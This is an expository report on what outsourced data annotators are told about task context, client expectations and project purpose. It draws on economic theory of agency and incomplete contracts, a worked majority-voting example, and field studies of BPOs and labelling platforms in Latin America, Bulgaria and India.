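# What data workers are told: task context, client expectations and project purpose in data annotation

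## Requesters, intermediaries and data workers

Data work is the human labour of collecting, sorting, labelling and checking the data from which machine-learning systems learn. A program learns to recognise bicycles from thousands of photographs in which people have marked the bicycles, and a chatbot learns much of its manner from answers that people wrote or ranked. Most large technology companies buy this labour from outside. The organisation that orders the data and will use it is called the requester, or the client when it buys through an intermediary. The people who do the work are called data workers, or annotators when the task is labelling. Requesters and workers seldom meet, so workers know only what someone along the way has told them about a job.

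### How an order travels

Orders reach data workers by two main routes, platforms and outsourcing companies. A platform is a website that hands out small paid tasks to dispersed workers; Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) is the best known. An outsourcing company, or BPO (for "business process outsourcing"), employs or contracts workers and manages them for clients, usually in its own offices. *A typology of artificial intelligence data work* (Muldoon, Cant and colleagues, 2024) divides the field into six types, based on whether the workers are dispersed contractors or employees on the premises, and whether the provider is a generalist, a specialist in AI data or part of the technology company itself. Whether workers are dispersed or on the premises matters more for who knows what, because it largely determines whether a worker has anyone to ask.

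On a platform, the requester itself divides the data into small tasks, writes the instructions (the document, video or briefing that sets out which labels exist and how to apply them), sets a price and posts the tasks. A worker, who may be on another continent, picks a task, reads the instructions and submits an answer. Software manages this process. Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022) point out in *CrowdWorkSheets*, a framework for documenting how crowdsourced labels were produced, that the requester then decides whether the work is good enough before paying for it. Requesters get little feedback from workers. On the platforms in Venezuela that Miceli and Posada (2022) studied in *The Data-Production Dispositif*, workers had no means of sending any.

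A BPO costs more per item, and the chain from client to annotator is longer. Chandhiramowuli, Taylor and colleagues (2023) spent 160 hours observing one BPO at two annotation centres in India. Its headquarters in Bangalore wins projects and distributes them to six centres in smaller cities and towns. At each centre, a manager talks to the client, team leads run daily operations, senior annotators check the work, and entry-level annotators, mostly recent graduates, do the annotation. New instructions and changes of priority pass down through these levels. Every evening a report goes back up, listing the number of tasks received, finished and left over, and the hours spent.

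Most BPOs also have a channel for passing questions and concerns up to the client, but how much gets through varies a lot. Muldoon and colleagues describe how a BPO's quality checkers notice edge cases, items that the written rules do not clearly settle, and report them to the client, who adjusts the instructions. *SAM 3*, a 2025 paper on a model that finds and outlines objects in images, describes a similar routine from the requester's side. The research team met weekly with the vendor, answered its questions about ambiguous items in a shared spreadsheet, and expanded the guidelines with each new case. Nearly all of this communication took place one level above the annotators, who then received feedback from the vendor's own quality team. At the Argentine BPO that Miceli and Posada visited, managers filtered workers' concerns so thoroughly that they hardly ever reached a client.

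Many supply chains include further intermediaries. Participants in a consultation on Africa for *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), a report for the German development agency GIZ, described layers of subcontracting that left workers unsure who was responsible for their wages or complaints. Microsoft staff post tasks on an internal platform whose workers come through outside vendors and sign non-disclosure agreements. In September 2025 Uber began a pilot in India that offers data labelling work to ride-hailing drivers in 12 cities. At the higher end of the pay scale, firms such as Mercor, Surge and Outlier supply AI companies with lawyers, bankers and programmers, at rates that can reach $150 an hour or more, according to Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026). Better-paid workers do not necessarily have closer contact with the client. In an account of such work in early 2026, excerpted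 by Longreads, a screenwriter named Fowler recalls queuing on a 24-hour Zoom call to discuss a task with a reviewer.

### What the work consists of

Tubaro, Casilli and Coville's *The trainer, the verifier, the imitator* (2020) sorts data work by whether workers prepare, verify or impersonate the AI system. Miceli and Posada split preparation into generating data and labelling it.

Labelling is the most common type of data work. With images, the worker may draw a rectangle around each car (a bounding box), trace its outline (a polygon), or divide the whole picture into regions such as road, pavement and sky (semantic segmentation). Segmenting one picture took around an hour on the Venezuelan platforms. With text, the worker usually chooses from a short list of labels. In one task, the choices were "Sexually Explicit", "Suggestive" and "Non-Sexual".

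In data generation, workers produce the raw data. One platform task paid $2.50 for a photograph of the worker's glasses prescription. Workers at the Argentine BPO photographed their own identity cards and then doctored the pictures so that a client could train a system to detect forged documents.

Later in a system's life, workers check the model's outputs. They judge which of two lists of search suggestions is better, or confirm that a post an algorithm has flagged breaks the rules. In one of the Indian centres, nearly 100 annotators verified shopping baskets for cashierless stores, mostly in richer countries, whenever the automatic billing failed. Such work can become impersonation, where a person does the machine's job while the customer believes the machine is doing it. Miceli and Posada found one such task, in which workers posed as an automated assistant to answer a social media company's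 users.

Rating and writing chatbot answers has grown out of these older tasks. A worker may compare two answers to the same question and explain which is better, write a model answer from scratch, or draw up a rubric, a list of criteria for scoring other answers. *The Algorithmic-Human Manager* (2026), which proposes a ladder of data jobs for gig workers in India, puts comparisons of outputs on its second tier and the scoring of answers against rubrics on its third. This work takes a different kind of skill from the older tasks. Two people can check a box drawn around a car against the car's edges, but which answer is better depends on who is judging, so the worker needs to know whose standard to apply.

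### How requesters score the work, and what "quality" means

Three methods are common, and large projects combine them.

The first method uses gold items, whose correct labels the requester has already decided. The requester slips them in among the ordinary items and counts how often the worker's label matches. A worker who matches 19 of 20 gold items scores 95%.

The second is agreement between workers. Several workers label the same item, and the requester keeps the majority label or sends disagreements to a reviewer. Raw agreement can be misleadingly high when one label dominates. If 90% of images contain no cyclist, two workers who ignore the images and randomly answer "no cyclist" nine times in ten will still agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Statisticians therefore use measures such as Cohen's kappa, which divides the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement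 above chance. These two workers would have an average kappa of zero.

The third is review by a more senior person. *StarFlow* (2025), a paper on turning sketches into software workflows, reports at least three independent review stages for each annotation, after a month-long pilot in which the researchers gave the vendor's annotators extensive feedback. In the Indian centres, whenever a checker changed an annotator's answer, the original counted as that annotator's error. These errors determined the annotator's accuracy rate, which was combined with speed and a mark for "goodwill" to give a performance score from 1 to 4. Sama, a BPO in Kenya and Uganda where Muldoon and colleagues did fieldwork, aimed for at least 95% accuracy on every project. Clients building self-driving vehicles sometimes wanted 98% or 99%.

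Gold items measure accuracy as a match with the requester's answers, while reviewers measure it as a match with what the BPO understands the requester to want. Agreement looks more democratic because it compares workers with one another, but Díaz and colleagues note that workers facing an ambiguous item tend to judge it from the requester's standpoint, often with little knowledge of the requester's goals. Workers who agree may therefore just be making the same guess. In the instructions Miceli and Posada read, an accurate answer is one that fits what the client believes to be true, and "quality" in this trade usually means the same thing.

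There is a decent case for scoring workers against the requester's labels, because the requester knows what it is building. Most of the Argentine workers gave that reason for deferring to the requester when in doubt. But such a score cannot reveal mistakes in the labels themselves, and it penalizes workers for conventions that nobody told them about. If one gold item in ten is an edge case that the requester settled by an unwritten rule, a worker who guesses that rule correctly half the time and gets everything else right will score 95%. That worker would fail on a project that demands 98%, despite having followed the written instructions without error.

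### Five layers of information

What a worker may know about a job falls into five layers, which an invented task can illustrate. A company orders labels for 50,000 street images, one of which shows a man sitting on the kerb beside a bicycle.

| Layer | What it covers | In the street-image task |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling rules | Which labels exist and how to apply them | Draw a tight box around every "pedestrian", "cyclist" and "vehicle". A cyclist is "a person riding a bicycle". No rule covers a person sitting next to one. |
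| Task context | Where the item comes from and what surrounds it | The image is a still from a video. Three seconds earlier the man was riding. |
| Client expectations | The standard by which the client accepts or rejects work, whether or not anyone has written it down | The client's reviewers count anyone within reach of a bicycle as a cyclist, and they send back loose boxes. |
| Project purpose | The product, its users and the decisions it will make | The labels will train the emergency brake of a delivery van. |
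| Terms | Pay, the grounds for refusing it, and the risk of disturbing content | Four cents an image and nothing for a rejected one. Some of the stills show crashes. |

The middle layers are distinct, although people often group them together as "unclear instructions". Adding one sentence to the rules ("a person beside a bicycle is a cyclist") would settle how to label this image, but the worker would still have no idea that a van was involved. A worker who was told about the van could understand that, for an emergency brake, overlooking the man is much worse than mislabelling him, but would not learn which label the client's reviewers prefer. If the client were a city counting its cyclists, the correct label would be essential.

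Real projects provide examples of each layer. One set of road-scene instructions that Miceli and Posada collected originally covered pedestrians sitting on the ground but not people lying down. The requester, who had apparently not thought of them, later had to add a label. Written expectations do not always reach annotators. *Scalable multilingual PII annotation for responsible AI in LLMs* (2025) describes a project on spotting personal data in several languages in which only reviewers could see the software's quality rubric section. Participants in GIZ's Africa consultation said that workers draw boxes and polygons without learning the dataset's purpose. Díaz and colleagues report that workers often cannot find out beforehand that a job contains violent or sexual material. This last layer, the terms of the work, differs from the other four because it mainly affects whether to take the job,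 and only indirectly which label to choose.

### What requesters cannot see

Requesters and data workers each know relevant things that the other does not, which economists call information asymmetry. A requester on a platform cannot directly see who is skilled, tired or clicking at random, and has limited ability to choose its workers. *A Guide for Manual Annotation of Scientific Imagery* (2025), written for research teams that need images labelled, warns that platform workers tend to move to easier or better-paid projects. It adds that, for difficult tasks that need a trained eye, the lack of direct contact with annotators may make acceptable work unattainable.

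Many of the tools and procedures used in data work address this problem. Sama kept records of which workers had specialised in which tasks. Elsewhere, according to GIZ, employers use cameras and software that times each item and flags idle periods. Scoring workers on gold items also addresses the problem, but a gold item only works while the worker cannot recognise it. There is therefore a defensible reason to withhold some information from workers deliberately, which complicates any simple call for openness.

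Workers also know about the data itself. When a new batch reached the Indian centres, the annotators who tried it out to set an hourly target were typically the first people to look at it closely. They saw unclear cases, such as a man standing on the kerb, before the client did, and a client that counts only finished tasks will not hear about them.

Three questions remain: what information data workers lack, how this affects their work, and whether the remedy is better rules, a stated purpose, or a way for workers to report back what they find. Observation and surveys can largely answer the first. Answering the other two requires comparing workers who get the information with workers who do not, while keeping the rest of the job the same.

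## How missing context could change labels

Since at least the 1970s, economists have studied workers who know different things from their employers. They usually assume that the worker knows more, so the standard theory covers what labellers know and their employers don't, but not the reverse.

### The principal-agent problem in labelling

In a principal-agent problem, one person (the agent) acts on behalf of another (the principal). Ross's *The Economic Theory of Agency* (1973) gives an early formal version. The principal sets a fee schedule, the agent picks an action, and the payoff depends on both the action and luck. Because the principal cannot easily monitor the action, the fee depends on the payoff. Ross remarks that when there are many agents, the fee may be the only way for the two sides to communicate. Platforms come close to this because a worker whose label the requester rejects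 learns that something was wrong, but often not what.

Arrow (1984), in *The Economics of Agency*, distinguishes two forms of the principal-agent problem. In hidden action, the principal cannot see what the agent does. A patient cannot check how diligent a doctor has been. In hidden information, the agent has noticed something that the principal has not, so the principal may see the action without knowing whether it was the right one. An annotator who clicks at random is a case of hidden action, while one who has noticed that half the "cyclists" in a batch are pushing their bicycles has hidden information.

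Formal models of crowdsourcing often focus on hidden action, meaning effort that the requester can't observe. In *Adaptive Contract Design for Crowdsourcing Markets* (2014), the requester posts a task and a contract, then sees only the outcome. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to people who rate chatbot answers. The company pays a base wage, plus a bonus if the annotator passes a test on gold items, and the annotator chooses the level of effort that benefits them most. In one version of the model, the annotator judges properly with probability θ and otherwise tosses a coin, so θ measures commitment. The model has no term for what the company didn't tell the annotator, so someone who used it to score workers would attribute every shortfall to lack of commitment.

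Economists call a principal who knows something the agent does not an "informed principal", the subject of Maskin and Tirole's *The Principal-Agent Relationship with an Informed Principal* (1990). *Strategic Information Revelation in Crowdsourcing Systems Without Verification* (2021) models such a principal, a platform that knows more than its workers about their characteristics, such as how capable they are, and chooses what to reveal. The platform's private knowledge does not include what the labels should mean.

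A requester can't define a word like "cyclist" for every case in advance. *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (Hart, 2017), the published version of a Nobel lecture, describes the same problem with a power plant that needs pure coal. Coal has many potential impurities, and nobody can define "pure" for all of them in advance. If ash turns out ten years later to be the impurity that matters, the mine may be within its rights to deliver ashy coal. Hart's central question is who has the right to decide what the contract leaves out. In the coal example the mine's owner has that right, whereas in data work the requester usually has it, through the power to reject work. Hart's formal models also assume that both sides can see what is missing when they renegotiate, but an annotator often cannot.

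*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) lists reasons for gaps in contracts. Drafters may fail to foresee a case, or may decide that covering it would cost too much. They may also leave a gap on purpose because they expect to know more later or because raising the point would give away something valuable. People then fill the gaps from law and custom. For example, no one expects a buyer who orders 100 pounds of peas to pay for rotten ones, even if the order doesn't mention rot. This works when both sides share the custom, but a client and an annotator who live on different continents and have never spoken may not share it.

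### Interpretation, effort and error reporting

Missing context could affect labels in three ways, and each calls for a different remedy.

Most directly, workers fill gaps in the rules with their own default interpretation. *In Search of Ambiguity* (Pradhan, Schaekermann and Lease, 2021) gives the example of the question "Is there a dog in this image?", which seems simple until the image shows a wolf or a wax model of a dog. A company training a self-driving car might care only about animals that the car must avoid, while an online shop might want its search engine to find toy dogs too. The paper distinguishes this kind of ambiguity from difficulty. An expert can settle a difficult image, but even an expert cannot settle an ambiguous one without knowing what the requester wants, so paying for more skill or care does not solve the problem.

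Missing context could also reduce effort. A worker who sees no point in a job may take less care over it, even on images that are easy to label. Bénabou and Tirole's *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation* (2003) offers a model of how this could happen. The principal knows something about the task, such as how difficult or enjoyable it is, and chooses a policy, which might be a bonus, closer surveillance or the disclosure of information. The agent infers something about the task from that policy and decides how hard to work. A generous bonus can therefore backfire if it suggests that the job is unpleasant. By the same logic, a worker who is asked to draw 5,000 boxes but not told why may conclude that nobody cares much about the result.

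Workers can infer something about a job from a requester's silence only if some other requesters on the platform explain theirs. Knowing the purpose also motivates only workers who value it. A worker who learns that the labels will improve a surveillance system could well become less careful.

Missing context can also keep workers from reporting problems with the instructions themselves. Suppose the instructions for the delivery van's street images tell workers to skip anyone less than 20 pixels tall, and a distant child is 15 pixels tall. A worker who knows that the labels will train an emergency brake has a reason to question the rule. A worker who doesn't know this will skip the child, which is correct under the instructions, and the requester will get no warning about the rule. The labels may be the same in both cases, since both workers may follow the rule.

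A worker who notices the problem still needs a way to report it and a reason to think reporting it is worthwhile. According to Díaz and colleagues, workers tend to see requesters as better informed because requesters supplied the data and the labels. They also say that requesters can block workers who send them feedback. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that annotators usually do not record which guideline they applied to which item. A requester looking at a wrong label therefore cannot tell whether the worker misapplied a rule or had no rule to apply.

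### A worked example

A hypothetical example shows how much interpretation alone can reduce label accuracy. A client orders labels for 1,000 images, with two possible labels for each. For 900 clear images, each worker chooses the correct label 95% of the time. The other 100 are edge cases where the correct label depends on an unwritten rule, and 70% of workers interpret them differently from the client and choose the wrong label.

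The client has three workers label each image and keeps the majority answer. If each worker is right with probability p, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are, which has probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

- Clear images: 0.95³ + 3 × 0.95² × 0.05 = 0.8574 + 0.1354 = 0.993
- Edge cases: 0.3³ + 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 = 0.027 + 0.189 = 0.216
- All images: (900 × 0.993 + 100 × 0.216) ÷ 1,000 = 0.915

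If the workers knew the rule and were as accurate on the edge cases as on the rest, the vote would be right on 99.3% of all images.

| | Clear images | Edge cases | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| One worker, rule unknown | 95% | 30% | 88.5% |
| Vote of three, rule unknown | 99.3% | 21.6% | 91.5% |
| One worker, rule known | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Vote of three, rule known | 99.3% | 99.3% | 99.3% |

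A single worker who knows the rule is more accurate than three who vote without knowing it, at a third of the price. Adding voters hardly helps. Overall accuracy is still 91.5% with five, and it falls towards 90% as the number grows, because the majority vote becomes nearly perfect on the clear images and nearly always wrong on the others.

The calculations assume that workers' answers for a given image are independent. That would not hold if workers compared notes on a forum, or if an image were so blurred that everyone misread it. If the same three people label all 100 edge cases and each sticks to one reading throughout, the expected accuracy is still 21.6%, but the edge cases will be either all right or all wrong, with a chance of nearly four in five that they are all wrong.

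Majority voting cancels random errors, but Pradhan and colleagues warn that it can amplify a bias that workers share. With two labels, voting lowers accuracy when fewer than half of workers favour the client's reading. If 70% of workers had favoured it, the vote would have raised accuracy on edge cases to 78.4%, and the missing rule would have done much less harm. So an unwritten rule does the most damage where most workers would naturally choose a different reading from the client's.

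Agreement scores then make the problem worse by penalizing workers who guess the client's rule when most of their colleagues don't. For example, two workers, Ana and Ben, might both be 95% accurate on clear images, but on edge cases Ana always guesses the client's rule and Ben always takes the popular reading. On clear images, each agrees with a randomly chosen colleague 90.5% of the time (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05). On edge cases, Ana agrees with a colleague 30% of the time and Ben 70%. Over the whole batch, Ana's agreement score is about 84% and Ben's about 88%. A manager who dismisses workers with low agreement will therefore dismiss Ana before Ben, although by the client's standard she is right on 95.5% of the images and he is right on 85.5%.

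Other checks also fail to reveal that a worker is missing a rule. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) proposes testing people who compare chatbot answers by having them label a random subset twice, since such comparisons often have no true label. Ben would pass this test on every edge case because he is consistently wrong. Liu and colleagues recommend gold items whose answers are highly certain, which is fair to workers but keeps edge cases out of the test. If the client instead drew gold items at random from the batch and treated its own labels as certain, a typical worker would score 88.5%. In the coin-tossing model, accuracy is (1 + θ)/2, where θ is the worker's commitment. That score therefore implies a commitment of 0.77, while the same worker's score on clear images implies 0.90. A client using this model would mistake errors caused by the missing rule for laziness, even though the worker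 was equally careful on all the images.

Disagreement among the workers is a partial warning. The three workers would disagree on about 63 of the edge cases and 128 of the clear images, so a client that reviewed every disagreement would find most of the edge cases among a larger number of ordinary mistakes. But on about 34 edge cases all three workers would give the same wrong label, and nothing would prompt a review.

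### The case for telling workers less

All of this assumes that the client has a correct answer in mind, which it sometimes should not. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish prescriptive annotation, in which workers apply one view set out in guidelines, from descriptive annotation, in which they give their own views. A researcher studying how people differ over hate speech wants descriptive annotation. Ana then has no client's reading to guess, and agreement between workers measures at best how subjective the task is. Workers who change their answers to suit the project's purpose spoil the data.

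Psychologists have long worried that subjects will give the results they think the experimenter wants. *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* (Orne, 1962) calls the cues that suggest what the experimenter hopes to find "demand characteristics", and opens with a 1908 remark that subjects cheerfully report whatever the investigator is most eager to hear. Similarly, a rater who knows that the ratings are meant to show that a new chatbot is safer than the old one can tell which answers the client would like. Knowing the purpose may also change how a worker interprets the question. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues found that annotators label the same things differently when asked a factual question than when asked a normative one. Someone who learns that the labels will decide which posts to remove may start judging whether a post deserves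 removal, even if the question was only whether it contains an insult.

Pay gives workers a further reason to conform. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, shows that when firms rely on subjective evaluation, workers have an incentive to echo their supervisors' opinions. *Why Yes Men*, a post about the paper on the blog Overcoming Bias, gives the example of a boss who has a rough estimate of some number and pays an employee to produce a better one. With no other check available, the boss has to reward the employee for coming close to the boss's estimate or to colleagues' estimates. Gold items and agreement scores work in much the same way. The employee then profits from finding out what the boss thinks, which adds nothing to what the boss knows. So the boss should hide the estimate and keep employees from comparing their own.

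This argument is strong when the requester wants evidence about something that doesn't depend on its own opinion, such as whether a chatbot's medical answer is true. It is much weaker for the man beside the bicycle, because the client decides whether he counts as a cyclist, and a worker who learns what the client thinks knows the right answer.

Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, give another reason for secrecy. In their model, a worker has two tasks, and only the worker knows which is easier. Under a transparent pay formula, the worker puts too much effort into the easier task. An annotator who knows about the emergency brake might similarly take great care over pedestrians and rush the vehicles. If the employer instead chooses at random between two formulas that weight the tasks differently, and does not reveal which one applies, a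 cautious worker balances effort between the tasks, much as students cover the whole syllabus when they cannot predict the exam questions. But secrecy also makes pay riskier. Ederer and colleagues prove that a transparent scheme does better when the worker has no private knowledge about the tasks, when the worker is not cautious enough, or when the employer has too little need for balanced effort. The employer in the model hides only the weights, so the result supports keeping gold items secret but gives little reason to hide what "cyclist" means.

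The most practical objection is that a good rule may make knowing the purpose unnecessary, as it would for the man beside the bicycle. Without a rule, knowing the purpose might even lead workers to disagree, since one may reason that the man could ride off at any moment and another that he is on foot. Outsiders can also read a written rule and object to it, as Röttger and colleagues note. But they accept that guidelines can only come close to covering every possible item. Facebook moderators' guidelines, which a whistleblower shared in 2021, ran to 300 pages, and Arrow counts the effort of understanding a complicated contract among its costs. Knowing the purpose could still help workers with cases that even long rules miss.

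Telling workers nothing about a task's purpose doesn't guarantee that they will judge independently. Orne (1979), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, describes the subject of an experiment as an active participant whose perception of the whole situation may affect behaviour. Workers who are used to judging from the requester's standpoint will probably guess at a purpose if nobody gives them one, and their guesses may differ.

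### What experiments should find

These views make different predictions about what happens when workers learn the purpose of a project.

| View | Expected result | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose guides interpretation | Labels on edge cases move towards the reading that suits the purpose, while clear items barely change | Opposite purposes produce the same labels |
| Purpose increases effort | Fewer slips on clear items as well, or more time spent on each | Only edge cases improve |
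| Purpose helps workers find errors | More useful reports of bad or missing rules, provided workers can send them | Informed workers report no more than others |
| Purpose encourages conformity | Labels move towards what the requester seems to want, without becoming more accurate by an outside standard | Accuracy by an outside standard improves |
| A complete rule is enough | No change on items that the rules already settle | Purpose still improves labels on those items |

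Interpretation and conformity are hard to tell apart because both move labels towards the client's view, so scoring workers against the client's labels cannot distinguish them. To do that, an experimenter needs items with an independently known answer, such as medical claims that later tests have settled, and a project purpose that gives workers a reason to prefer the wrong answer.

To separate interpretation from effort, an experimenter could give two groups the same pictures of real and toy dogs, telling one group that the labels are for a self-driving car and the other that they are for a toy shop. If purpose guides interpretation, the groups should label the toys differently. If it only increases effort, both groups should label the toys alike and make fewer mistakes on the real dogs. Testing whether a rule is enough without the purpose would take four groups: one given the rule, one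 the purpose, one both and one neither.

The choice of items matters as much as the choice of groups. Suppose that in the worked example, telling workers the purpose raised the share who chose the client's reading of the edge cases from 30% to 50%. A single worker's accuracy over the whole batch would rise only from 88.5% to 90.5%, so an experimenter who sampled images at random and reported one overall score could easily miss the large effect on the edge cases.

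## Field studies: what outsourced data workers are told

Several research teams have watched data workers at their desks or signed up for the platforms themselves. In the broadest study, Miceli and Posada studied an Argentine BPO and Venezuelans working on three platforms. They call the BPO Alamo and the platforms Clickrating, Tasksource and Workerhub. Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (*Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, 2020) had earlier followed three image-labelling projects at firms in Buenos Aires and Sofia. In India, Wang, Prabhat and Sambasivan (*Whose AI Dream?*, 2022) interviewed annotators who mostly labelled images for self-driving cars, and Chandhiramowuli and colleagues sat beside annotators at two centres.

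| Study | Site and date | Sample | Main finding about information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miceli and Posada | One BPO in Argentina and three platforms in Venezuela, 2019–2021 | 210 instruction documents; interviews with 41 data workers, 6 managers and 8 requesters; observation | Instructions reflect requesters' assumptions, and workers can seldom question them |
| Miceli and colleagues | BPOs in Buenos Aires and Sofia, 2019 | 24 interviews with annotators, managers and engineers; several weeks of observation | Annotators often do not know the purpose, and they settle doubts by asking superiors |
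| Wang and colleagues | Annotators in India, managers and requesters in several countries, 2020–2021 | 25 annotators, 10 industry experts and 12 requesters, all by interview | Annotators have no direct channel to requesters, and their suggestions rarely get through |
| Chandhiramowuli and colleagues | Two centres serving one Indian company, 2022 | 160 hours of observation; conversations with 30 annotators and 15 team leads and managers; 9 long interviews | Performance scores discourage annotators from tackling ambiguous items |

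The four rows draw on fewer independent sources than their number suggests. Both Latin American papers include people called Nati, Noah and Elisabeth at the Argentine firm, as well as Eva, the founder of the Bulgarian firm, and Dean, an engineer in Germany. Both also quote Eva's remark that labelling problems come less from laziness than from misunderstood requirements. The Argentine firm also took part in later co-design workshops. The Venezuelan interviews and the two Indian studies are new evidence, although Ding Wang is an author of both Indian studies. The Indian interviewers also knew the earlier work and cite it as agreeing with their findings.

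The four studies can show what information workers lacked and how they managed without it, but not how many labels were wrong, because none of the studies checked labels against a known correct answer.

### Platforms: one document, often in English

Most of the Venezuelan workers received no briefing beyond the instruction document. Miceli and Posada read these documents closely for what requesters had taken for granted. They describe typical passages but don't count how many documents share each fault, so it is hard to say how common each one is.

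One task asked workers to sort photographs of faces into White, African American, Latinx or Hispanic, Asian, Indian, and Ambiguous. They were to choose "Ambiguous" only if they could not identify the person's race. Many of the Latin American workers said these categories made no sense to them. Miceli and Posada trace the list to American ideas of race and of legally protected groups, and suspect that the requester cared mainly about legal risk. The labels alone don't show where an American would draw the line between White and Latino, and a worker in Caracas has little reason to know.

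Smaller assumptions of the same kind turned up elsewhere. The examples for "mail truck" showed only US Postal Service vehicles. "Foreign language" meant any language other than English, so Spanish-speaking workers had to label Spanish as foreign.

Gonzalo, a Workerhub worker, said hate speech was hard to label because the requester's many examples were simpler than the posts he was given. He had to judge the context himself, knowing that the requester would mark him wrong if it disagreed. For example, he thought the requester would not count a demand to kick Latinos out as hateful, but that a Latino would. He had the definition and knew broadly what hate-speech labels were for, but the client's expectations were unclear to him because he could not tell where the requester's threshold lay.

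In another task, workers had to decide whether images were racist. The researchers found an antisemitic cartoon showing figures in skullcaps inside an oven, and learned that the requester had told workers not to count such content as racist. The rule was clear, but the requester did not tell workers the reason for it. Workers could not tell whether the requester had a separate label for antisemitism in another task or had made a bad rule.

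Requesters could give exact instructions when they wanted to. Instructions for a social media company defined a post as "building awareness" if its purpose was to give information about a brand or product. A post praising a restaurant's karaoke and food counted, but one that mentioned eating there only in passing did not. An attentive worker could guess from this rule, without being told, that the company was interested in commercial posts.

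Some gaps had more ordinary causes. Requesters wrote the instructions for a task called "How dirty is this" with images in mind, then sent videos without updating the document, and some workers could not see how to apply it. Tasksource and Clickrating gave instructions only in English, and Workerhub's automatic translations contained errors. Most of the workers knew little English and relied on Google Translate. Yolima, who worked for Tasksource, made most of her mistakes in bathrooms, because the platform used a different name for what she would call a shower. A Spanish glossary would have helped her, but an explanation of what the bathroom pictures were for probably would not have.

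The documents were clearer about punishment. Requesters warned that they would ban people who gave low-quality answers and would not pay them. In one set of instructions, the requester assured raters that it valued their individual opinions, then ended by threatening to ban anyone whose responses were low quality. A rater could reasonably wonder whether an unusual opinion counted as low quality. This requester blurred the earlier distinction between asking workers for their own views and asking them to apply the client's.

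Workers on all three platforms could neither change the labels nor suggest changes. Clickrating came closest to allowing this, because its rating tasks let workers comment on the results they were judging. Asking questions elsewhere carried a risk. Juan, who worked on Workerhub, lost his account despite his high accuracy and never learned why. He could have asked in the platform's Discord chat channel, but he believed that asking was enough to get a person banned. Workers earned about $20 a week on average, while the Venezuelan minimum wage was, by their account, around $1 a month. They could not withdraw anything until their balance reached between $5 and $12, and workers who were banned before then lost what they had earned.

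### "Think like a machine"

Besides handing out documents, Tasksource employed Latin American coaches, who taught new workers in unpaid, week-long online courses that the platform called boot camps. A worker named Cecilia recalled the coaches telling her that, to succeed, she had to "think like a machine and not like a human". To explain why, they gave the example of a worker who labels a police car as an ordinary car. They said that a self-driving car trained on that picture would take police cars for ordinary cars, and that if it crashed into one, the worker would be at fault.

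Miceli and Posada interpret this as training in obedience that also shifts the blame for failures onto workers. But the coaches also told workers the project's purpose. Cecilia knew what the product was and had heard a reason for one of its labels, which is more than many BPO annotators knew. So a company can tell workers the purpose and still not let them question a rule.

The example is also technically weak. A vehicle that mistakes a police car for an ordinary one should still avoid hitting it, and the distinction probably matters more for giving way to a siren. A worker who remembered the story would know that the label was important, but not how to label an unmarked police car or a private security van. Explaining the purpose this way may make workers more careful, but it gives them little help with edge cases.

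Tasksource did not tell workers the client's standard either. Rodolfo, another Tasksource worker, complained that the platform expelled people whose work wasn't what it considered right, even if they had followed the instructions thoroughly.

### What a briefing adds, and what it leaves out

At Alamo, briefings varied with the project. Sometimes the client emailed the instructions as a PDF, and an area manager passed them to a project manager, who put together a team. For harder projects, the team then went through the instructions together until everyone read them the same way, a process staff called "criteria alignment". Team leaders were available for questions and could contact the client about inconsistencies. Alamo's most important client, a large e-commerce corporation, spent considerable time and money on training the workers for each project, and wrote the instructions together with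 Alamo's project managers and team leaders.

The same client commissioned the pictures of genuine and doctored identity cards. Workers had to photograph their own documents and those of family members, which caused some unease and raised questions. A manager told Miceli and Posada that the managers had to convince workers that nobody would use the cards for a crime. They could not reveal too much of the client's idea, because Alamo had signed a non-disclosure agreement. The company had a special interface built to protect the images, and every worker signed a consent form.

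Later the same workers labelled the pictures as authentic or fake, outlined the part they had altered, and recorded the type of change, such as a new address or headshot. By then they could probably guess the project's general purpose, and they didn't need to know anything about the product to label a card "address has been modified" when they had just changed the address themselves. The withheld information mattered far more to whether they should hand over a relative's identity card, and to how meaningful a signature on a consent form was. The project is therefore good evidence of how withholding information affects consent, but poor evidence of how it affects label quality.

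Miceli and colleagues watched a team in Sofia label photographs of damaged cars for a Spanish client. Annotators picked the damaged part from a list, drew a polygon around the damage, and classified its type and severity. The client had sent software made for the job and step-by-step instructions with example pictures. Only Eva had any idea of the purpose, and hers was vague. She believed the client was building an app through which drivers could report damage to insurers or car rental companies. Ali, who chose and briefed the annotators and checked their work, did not know the purpose and had not asked. He said the instructions normally contained "all we need".

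Ali may have been right. An insurer might judge severity by the cost of repair, and a rental company by whether the car can go out again the next day, so knowing the purpose might have helped workers rate a deep scratch on a door. But if the client's document defined each level of severity well, it would have added nothing. The client asked the researchers not to publish the labels, so outsiders cannot tell whether knowing the purpose would have helped.

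Annotators at the Bulgarian firm often did not know what their labels were for. This was less common at Alamo, the Argentine firm. Language and contracts may explain some of the difference. The Bulgarian firm had three salaried employees and a pool of about 60 freelancers, nearly all of them refugees from the Middle East. Ali translated Eva's briefing into Arabic for those who needed it. Alamo's workers were salaried, worked in one office and spoke the same language as their managers.

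Briefings are also among the first things companies cut when a project is late. The Indian annotators told Wang and colleagues that companies usually gave new recruits about two weeks of general training, mostly in tools and procedures, followed by a few days on the guidelines and data before each project. Under pressure, companies sometimes skipped the project training. People who joined halfway through sat next to a more experienced colleague and watched. Companies had attracted many of these annotators, all graduates, with talk of artificial intelligence and had even tested their programming, but the general training hardly mentioned how AI systems would use the labels.

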